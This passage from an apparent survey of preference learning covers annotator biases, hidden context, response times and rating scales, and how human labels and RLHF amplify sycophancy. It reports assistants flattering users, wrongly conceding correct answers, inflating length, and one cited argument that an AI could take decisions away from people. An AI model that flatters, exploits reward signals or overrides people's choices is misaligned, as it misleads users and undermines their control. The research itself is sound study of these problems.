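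To apply the most successful approach to preference labels, a developer would need some comparisons for which the annotators' true preferences are known. Factual questions could provide these, but annotators may make different errors on factual questions than on matters of tone or taste. Shah and colleagues similarly say that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### When the model of human error is wrong

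In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then inferred their goals from their actions. Assuming that a biased person made only random errors could produce worse estimates than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether.

With the correct model, however, most biases made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned far ahead acted much the same however much they valued speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver made the mistake of going off the road to overtake when they cared a lot about speed, and merged normally otherwise, so their behaviour showed how much speed mattered to them.

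Preference labels work similarly. An annotator who never erred would choose the better of two answers every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better. An annotator who follows the choice formula with β = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 95% of the time when it is three, so how often the annotator errs reveals the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues prove a version of this for choices between two actions, where random errors make a person's goals fully identifiable although perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing.

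Their model of prospect theory was the only one that never made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did in their random environments. For the other biases, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength often gave better results than assuming random errors. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how accurate a model of human behaviour must be to infer a person's goals. It first shows that, however small the difference between the model and the person, a case can be constructed in which the inferred goals are badly wrong. But constructing it requires changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the researcher recorded, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

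Their second result sets a limit on the damage under more ordinary conditions:

average squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the probabilities of a person's actions depend on their goals. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. The main condition is that making an option more rewarding should not eventually make it less popular. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better should not lead them to choose vanilla. In simulations and in a computer game played by real people, Hong and colleagues report that small modelling errors also caused only small errors in the inferred goals.

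The two papers are consistent, because treating a short-sighted person as merely error-prone is a large modelling error. The limit is reassuring only for developers whose model is close to the truth. The standard formula is not close for the Linda problem, since it predicts that most people will choose the better answer, but most choose the worse one. Both papers study people carrying out tasks, so their findings may not apply when people compare AI replies.

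### Information missing from the data

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's biases, who the annotator was, and which question they were answering. The paper shows how training combines all these influences into one score.

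They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

The chatbot should therefore mention the grants if we want to maximise average benefit. But 80% of the labels favour leaving them out, so the reward model learns to score answers without them higher. The labels would be identical if low-income students gained only 2 points, although the average would then be −0.4 and leaving the grants out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average value, because they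 record which answer each person prefers and not by how much.

When a dataset compares every pair of answers equally often, the standard formula ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Y then ranks first with a score of 70%, ahead of X with 60%, even though most annotators prefer X to Y.

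| Reply | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 60% |
| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 20% |

The reward model gives Y the highest score, although most people prefer X. Without Z in the dataset, X would win, so a developer can change the result by adding an answer that nobody ranks first. The larger group of annotators could also make X win by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would lower the count for Y to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

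Hidden context does less harm when it affects every answer in the same way. If each person's deviation from the average is random, independent and similarly distributed for every answer, the formula usually still ranks the answers by average value. A bias towards confident or flattering replies breaks this condition because it favours some answers over others.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. In one version, an answer has a mean score μ and a spread s, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is

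P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. A wide spread brings the probability closer to 50%, much as a low β does, but the model learns the spread from the labels without an outside judge.

They tested this by combining the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF without telling the model which half each label came from. The text of the replies explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpful half alone and 77% for the harmless half alone. The drop showed that the model was missing relevant information, but not which information.

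The spread also helped the reward models reject jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. One of the new models did so for 32.1% when it used average scores, but for 13.4% when it used the bottom of each answer's range of scores. Either way, it identified helpful replies with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from marking down disputed answers, since the range of scores did not help by itself. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models.

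Recording the context is better when possible, because it lets the developer score helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When the missing context is the person's own taste, a few of their earlier choices may reveal it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Such a model would help with differences in taste, but it would treat a bias that the person shows in every example as another preference.

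### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks paternalism, since it uses an AI model to determine that people did not mean what they chose. They say they intervene only where decades of psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. They add that biases which help people decide quickly should not pass unexamined into a language model whose answers users may accept without much question.

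The reply is convincing when an answer is wrong by a standard that the annotators themselves accept. Someone who wants to know which statement about Linda is more likely has no reason to want an answer that can't be true. But the annotator and the judge must also understand the question in the same way. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take "probable" in the Linda problem to mean something like "plausible", in which case their answer may be sensible.

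The reply is weaker for choices that depend on values. BRU includes the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already invested. An annotator who prefers advice to finish a difficult degree may be committing this fallacy, or may value keeping commitments. Experiments showing that the fallacy is common cannot establish which is true of this annotator. Horter and colleagues also assume that a true preference lies behind the biased one. As Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some annotators have no preference to recover, and in those cases the "corrected" label contains only the judge's opinion.

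Leaving β at 1 also makes an assumption, that every choice is equally good evidence of what people want, and it would have trained the model to give the wrong answer about Linda. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that every method must make some such assumption, so the objection is strongest against leaving the decision to an AI judge whose assumptions nobody has examined. Horter and colleagues' formula limits the judge's power over any one label, since a β between 0 and 1 can reduce a choice's weight to zero but never count it as a vote for the other answer. Across several labels, though, the judge can still overrule a large majority.

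Armstrong and Mindermann describe a stronger version of this reasoning, in which an AI system would have a reason to take decisions away from people if it were confident about their true goals and equally confident that they pursue those goals badly. A system could also make the opposite mistake. If it shows people manipulative advertisements and assumes that they choose rationally, it will conclude from their purchases that they wanted the products.

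A developer could ask annotators to review the labels that a judge considers biased, and lower β only when they agree with the judge. This would leave the final decision to the people whose preferences are at stake, but the judge's objection could influence them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds after Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a problem about rational choice. An annotator who accepts the judge's objection may have recognised a mistake, or may simply have been persuaded.

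## Response times, confidence and explanations

A preference label records only which answer the annotator chose. Developers can also record how long the annotator took to decide, and ask how sure they were and why they chose that answer. This information might show more than the choice itself, especially how much better the chosen answer was.

### Why close decisions take longer

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978. In the model, a person choosing between A and B gathers evidence in small, noisy steps. Evidence for A pushes a running total up, and evidence for B pushes it down. The person picks A if the total reaches an upper boundary at +a, and B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a. The drift v is the average speed at which the total moves towards A, and it grows with the strength of the preference for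 A. The boundary a measures caution, because a person with a higher boundary waits for more evidence.

Suppose we score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then over many decisions

mean choice = tanh(av)

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives

mean choice / mean time = v/a

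The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)). This is the standard choice formula, with v as the score gap and 2a as β, so a cautious person is also a reliable one. With a = 1, the model predicts:

| Drift v | Share choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
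| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |

Choices are more informative than response times when the preference is weak, but less informative when nearly everyone chooses A. As v rises from 0 to 0.5, the share choosing A rises by 23 percentage points, while the mean time falls by only 8%. Between v = 2 and v = 3, the share rises by less than two points, but the mean time falls by 31%. With 100 answers to each question, we would expect only about two people to choose B at v = 2 and none or one at v = 3, but the mean times would differ by about four standard errors. A single time is much less useful, since at v = 2 its standard deviation is two-thirds of its mean.

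A slow answer can also come from a cautious person. If preference strength, v, stays at 0.5 and caution, a, rises from 1 to 2, the mean time more than triples to 3.05 and the ratio halves. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to rank one person's preferences by strength, but not to compare the preferences of people who differ in caution.

### Learning from quick choices

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio to find a person's favourite option in a limited time. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip most products. The skips look identical, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

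The researchers used data from three earlier experiments. In one, 42 people chose between food gambles, each of which would give them one of two foods at random. In another, 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed reference snack. In the third, 39 people chose between two snacks. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person, simulated that person's answers, and tested how often each method picked the wrong favourite. Using times as well as choices reduced the errors in all three datasets. Using choices alone led to even more errors when the system concentrated on close pairs, which take longer to answer and are hard to identify in advance.

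The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these tests show how much response times help if the model is right. Li and colleagues also assumed that an option's value is a weighted sum of known features, and that each person needs a fixed, known time to take in the options before deciding. The assumption about this fixed time mattered little here, since the method worked about as well on raw response times, but the average person needed less than a second to take in the options.

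Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural reward models. They scored choices as ±1, as above, and set a = 1, so that the reward gap r is the mean choice divided by the mean time. The obvious loss for a choice Y is

(Y − r × t)²

where t is the predicted mean time for that pair. If t is 10% too high, r comes out 9% too low. Their corrected loss also uses the time T that the person actually took and a rough first estimate r₀ of the gap:

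(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

If t is 10% too high and r₀ is 10% too low, r is now less than 1% too low. The corrected loss gave more accurate rewards in a test on pairs of images, but the researchers had again simulated both the choices and the response times.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies how to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, and tests its model on real choices from the food gambles. Adding response times raised the model's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when it had 16 examples, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% when it had four.

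### When a few people care a lot

Response times might also help with the college admissions chatbot, where a majority mildly disliked reading about grants and a minority gained a great deal. Suppose 80% of annotators have a drift of 0.5 against mentioning the grants and 20% have a drift of 10 in favour. The average drift is 1.6 in favour, but with a = 1 only 42% of choices would favour mentioning them. Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean response time gives −0.22, which still has the wrong sign.

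In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) found a way to recover the average preference even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, then average the results. With a boundary of a = 1, a choice made after 0.1 units of time has a weight of about 9, one made after 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one made after 1 has a weight of 0.16. They prove that the weighted average is correct for any mix of preferences, provided everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary. They estimate the boundary from how rare very fast answers are.

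The method performed as well as one that knew the boundary in advance, both on simulated data and on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. But giving fast answers more weight would be risky in paid annotation, where they may come from people who barely read the replies. Random clicks would add noise, and a few people who always click on the longer reply could outweigh many careful annotators.

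### Reading time and deciding time

People choose between snacks in a second or two, but they take much longer to read replies from a language model. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people took 79 seconds per comparison on average when they read the replies and 136 seconds when they heard them, although they rated the two versions about equally difficult. A researcher who treated slow answers as weak preferences would wrongly conclude that the listeners had weaker preferences than the readers.

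The time spent deciding could easily be too small a part of these totals to detect. For someone with the average boundary in the food gambles (1.44), even a choice between equally good options takes only about two seconds on average. A 3% change in reading speed would alter a 79-second comparison by more than that. People may deliberate longer over text than over food. However, Sawarni and colleagues note that the time needed to take in the options may depend on the text, so subtracting the same number of seconds from every response time would not isolate the time spent deciding.

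Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to reproduce the order. For two comparisons, let s₁ be the score gap in the faster one and s₂ the gap in the slower one, both measured as chosen minus rejected. Training maximises

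exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

The first factor rewards the model for giving the faster choice a larger gap, and the second is the standard choice formula. This requires faster choices to tend to be stronger within a group, but the drift-diffusion model doesn't have to be exactly right.

With simulated response times, the method matched the standard formula using 61% to 83% as much data. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI replies, with four annotations per pair. They tested the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Response times did poorly as a measure of preference strength. Using annotators' statements of whether their preference was slight or clear raised the benchmark score by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it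 by 3.0 points.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because annotators also had to rate strength, judge separate qualities and write justifications, all of which lengthened the recorded time. Response times might work better with a simpler form. Agreement between annotators worked well, but measuring it requires several labels per pair.

Starting the clock after the annotator finishes reading helps only if the annotator hasn't already decided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used the mouse to track annotators' reading and found that they often decided before reaching the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Some of the information about preference is therefore in the reading itself.

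### What people look at

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to predict which reply a user prefers from mouse movements and gaze. They note that only 1–3% of chatbot users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas mouse movements are available from many more. In their study, 59 online workers asked language models about topics of their choice while the website recorded their mouse movements and tracked their gaze through a webcam. For 695 pairs of replies, reward models that used only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, while a model that also used reading behaviour reached 64%.

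Mouse data was more useful than gaze data overall, especially for long replies, which people had to scroll through. For short replies, the model relied more on gaze. People also read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one, so the same behaviour can mean different things depending on where it occurs on the screen.

The gain may be overstated. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the pairs they later used for testing. They also recorded mouse activity on the page where people rated the replies, so some of the signal could come from filling in the rating form, which ordinary users don't do. Still, training eight language models on the predicted preferences improved their replies nearly three times as much as training on predictions from text alone, which suggests the extra signal is useful.

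### Turning "much better" into a number

Developers can also simply ask how much better an answer is. One way to use the reply is to add a margin m to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where σ is the logistic curve. A margin of 3 for "much better" tells the reward model to separate the two scores by more than it would otherwise. Lambert reports that Meta used a margin for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3. Another way is to multiply the ordinary loss by m, as if the same label had occurred m times.

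*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the two. When annotators call an answer much better (m = 3) and the reward model already scores it one point higher, the loss is 2.13 with a margin and 0.94 with a multiplier. The paper warns that such a high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. But training follows the slope of the loss, not its size, and the slopes tell a different story:

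| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Slope of the ordinary loss | With a margin of 3 | With a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In every case the slope raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. At a gap of 1, the two methods have about the same slope. They differ most when the model is badly wrong, where the multiplier's slope is nearly three times as steep as the margin's, and when it is clearly right, where the margin keeps widening the gap. *APLOT* (2025) shows that this effect fades only once the gap exceeds the margin. A multiplier therefore seems riskier if some "much better" labels are mistakes, and a margin seems riskier if annotators use that label too freely.

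Both methods need numbers that annotators did not provide. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the levels evenly by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sorts answers into good, normal and bad, then multiplies the loss by 1 for a pair at the same level, 3 for neighbouring levels and 10 for a good answer against a bad one. The order of the levels is sensible, but the labels don't justify weighting a good-bad pair ten times as heavily as a pair at the same level.

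*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids a fixed scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. Its instructions are written for a language model and give the example of a request for a poem about dogs, with one answer about a dog and the other about a cat. People could answer the same kind of question, but they would have to read four replies.

The scale should also let annotators mark a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that without this option, a reward model will misestimate the strength of preferences when annotators consider some pairs equal, even if it ranks the answers correctly.

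### Whether people know how sure they are

A person's confidence is calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. In 1982 Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed studies of calibration and found that people tended to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. If annotators behave similarly, they will overstate their confidence on close comparisons, where it would be most useful to know that they were unsure.

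Those studies used factual questions, whose answers can be checked. The nearest equivalent for preferences is checking whether people make their confident choices again. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. By the same calculation as before, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. "Much better" would then mean a gap about twice as large as "slightly better", which fits evenly spaced margins of 1 and 2 better than a steep scale. But with so few comparisons, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

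Repeated questions like these could help developers set margins from annotators' behaviour instead of guessing. Developers could set them separately for each annotator, since one may choose "much better" where another would choose "slightly better".

### Asking for words instead of clicks

Annotators can give written feedback on what was wrong with an answer as well as choosing the better one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two replies and marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages in order, from first to last, and each improved version formed a training pair with the version before it. Each comparison gave an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. It took annotators 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, probably because most of the work was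 reading two long replies.

The extra pairs provide less information than ten separate comparisons would, because they all come from one person's reading of the same two replies. They also depend on the rewriting model correctly identifying what the annotator disliked. But they give the reward model information about which part of a reply to change, which a plain label can't provide.

An interview can start without any replies to compare. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes one such method, generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model asks a person open questions, or invents borderline cases for them to judge, then uses the conversation to predict their answers to new cases. The study tested GATE on article recommendations, moral questions and rules for valid email addresses, and compared it with having people label examples or write their own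 instructions.

The study concludes that interviews were sometimes more accurate and took less effort. One answer, such as "I don't want celebrity news", can replace many labels. But such an answer can be too broad. The person might happily read an article about a singer they like, and a few labelled examples would help reveal such exceptions. The paper suggests that interviewers could choose better questions by tracking what they are still uncertain about.

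In 2024 Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues trained an interviewer in a follow-up called STaR-GATE. They rewarded questions that made a good final reply more probable, and the trained model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. But language models played the interviewees, each with preferences the researchers had fixed in advance. Such a test can show whether an interviewer discovers existing preferences, but not what happens to real people who haven't made up their minds.

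### Whether the reasons are real

An explanation is useful only if it relates to the choice, but annotators can fluently justify choices they never made. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar case in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. An annotator who favours the first reply on the screen would probably not mention its position either.

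Asking people for their reasons can also change what they choose. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for those who first analysed their reasons. In a later study by Wilson and colleagues, students who explained their feelings about some posters chose different ones to take home than students who didn't, and were less satisfied with them weeks later. The researchers suggest that people who give reasons base their judgment on whatever is easiest to put into words. Raters asked to explain their choice between AI replies might therefore give more weight to length or formatting than to tone.

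These findings mainly cast doubt on explanations as reports of what caused a choice. If an annotator writes that a reply gives the wrong date, a developer can check the date, whether or not it influenced the annotator, but there is nothing to check in "It felt more trustworthy." Explanations are therefore most useful for finding errors in replies, where thinking about reasons may well improve the judgment, and least useful for learning about taste. When the goal is to learn about taste, it seems safer to record the choice before asking for an explanation.

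Interviews have no such safeguard, because the questions come first. A model that asks whether someone worries about the environmental cost of a holiday may uncover an old concern or create a new one, and the answer looks the same either way. Correctly predicting the person's later answers doesn't show which happened if the interview influenced those answers too. A better test would have some people judge the new cases before the interview and others afterwards, then compare the two groups. Researchers could also interview the same person twice, some weeks apart, with questions from different models. If the interviews led to different predictions, at least one would reflect the questions more than the person, unless the person had changed their mind.

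## When raters prefer answers that serve them badly

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks an assistant which of three models has it. One reply names the first model, and the other says none of them has it. A rater who sees only the conversation may well prefer the first reply, because it seems to solve the shopper's problem. The rater may feel sure of this choice, give a sensible reason for it and repeat it a week later. If the first model doesn't have 8K resolution, the label rewards a false claim, and asking the rater again would not reveal the error.

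Raters often can't see what matters most about an answer, because facts take time to check and the consequences of advice come later. Length, a confident tone and agreement with the user are obvious immediately, so raters rely on them. The reward model scores the same text and learns to reward the same cues, and training then steers the assistant towards answers with more of them.

### Confident answers with errors in them

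*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of the confidence cue. Crowdworkers checked language models' answers for ten kinds of error, and other people rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers. For comparison, they checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. In cautious answers they reported more factual errors than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

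Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. That correlation alone proves little, since good answers may sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although the researchers knew what they were looking for and concede that their annotations were not strictly unbiased.

Splitting "Which answer is better?" into separate questions doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression apparently affected their answers to later questions.

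### Answers that agree with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether existing labels favored answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpful half of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices from these features, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model did.

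Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the strongest. People were also more likely to choose truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

The assistants of the time were nevertheless very sycophantic. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. But optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so these labels did not consistently encourage sycophancy.

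### How training enlarges a small preference

Even a six-point preference can have a large effect. As in the example of stressed raters, full training multiplies the odds of the favoured kind of reply by exp(score gap/τ), where τ sets the drift penalty. Suppose agreeing with a false claim raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The score gap is then log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With τ at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about 11-fold. A model that agreed with the claim 20% of the time before training would agree 74% of the time afterwards, and one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to 10%.

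Scores vary from reply to reply, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general condition. Training makes agreement more common if the average of exp(score/τ) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. This average depends heavily on the few best-scoring replies. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, the result depends on how hard the developer trains it:

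| Training | Average of exp(score/τ), agreeing replies | Average, correcting replies | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (τ = 2) | 1.35 | 1.65 | 45% |
| Heavy (τ = 0.5) | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

A developer who stopped after light training would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts. The reward models gave the factual replies a higher average score on most questions, but favoured the agreeing replies on roughly 30–40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

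Answers grow longer in the same way. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an older experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement to chat models.

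### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

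Whether a useful extra signal has this effect depends on its weight. If the main reward gives an honest correction one point more than a flattering reply, and a reward based on users' clicks gives the flattering reply two points more, the flattering reply gets the higher combined score once clicks have more than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and the standard evaluations looked good, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call.

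This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much the clicks contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how people rate flattering advice and how it affects them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict that members of an online forum had blamed on the person asking for advice. They read an AI reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

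| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

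Each person in the two experiments saw only one version of the reply, so the results apply more directly to thumbs-up clicks than to comparisons. Someone who read both replies might have noticed that only one considered the other person's point of view. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. In the second experiment, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some of the flattering advice may have been fair.

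*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines user feedback on Anthropic's Claude and finds that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When the distortion had actually occurred, the share was well below average for values and actions, but still above average for beliefs. This may be because people regret bad advice after acting on it, while those who still believe something false have no reason to complain.

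### How far human labels are to blame

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that annotators generally reward flattery. They count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for a correction or a caveat, because agreement is the right response when the user is right. They used an AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, to rate how agreeable the answers were in three human preference datasets. The last column of the table below excludes ties.

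| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Preferred the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Even so, 59% is more than the 56% that produced an 11-fold increase in the example above. The researchers also acknowledge that a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn from the valid ones that agreement is good in general.

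The datasets differ most on invalid claims about moral and personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The choice of raters and their instructions may explain some of this variation, but the questions and answers also differed.

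Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asks the question also judges the answers. Someone who shares the misconception in a question will mistake agreement for accuracy. The result from Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but they have not tested the conjecture itself.

When people judge answers to requests for personal advice, they may reward comfort more than endorsement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 such requests and finds that the preferred ones offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

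Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which might avoid annotators' biases. But AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values such as empathy and supportiveness that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed them. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points, while values picked at random had effects in both directions. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question, with no further training, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, an effect that better labels would not remove.

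### Judging after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which raters judge advice after seeing its simulated consequences. A language model generates these because real consequences would take time to appear and might harm people.

In their main test, which resembles the television example, a simulated shopper with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks an assistant about three products. The assistant can see every feature and price, but the shopper learns the features only from the assistant. The shopper then buys one product or none. A judge compares two such conversations, either straight away (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement (hindsight).

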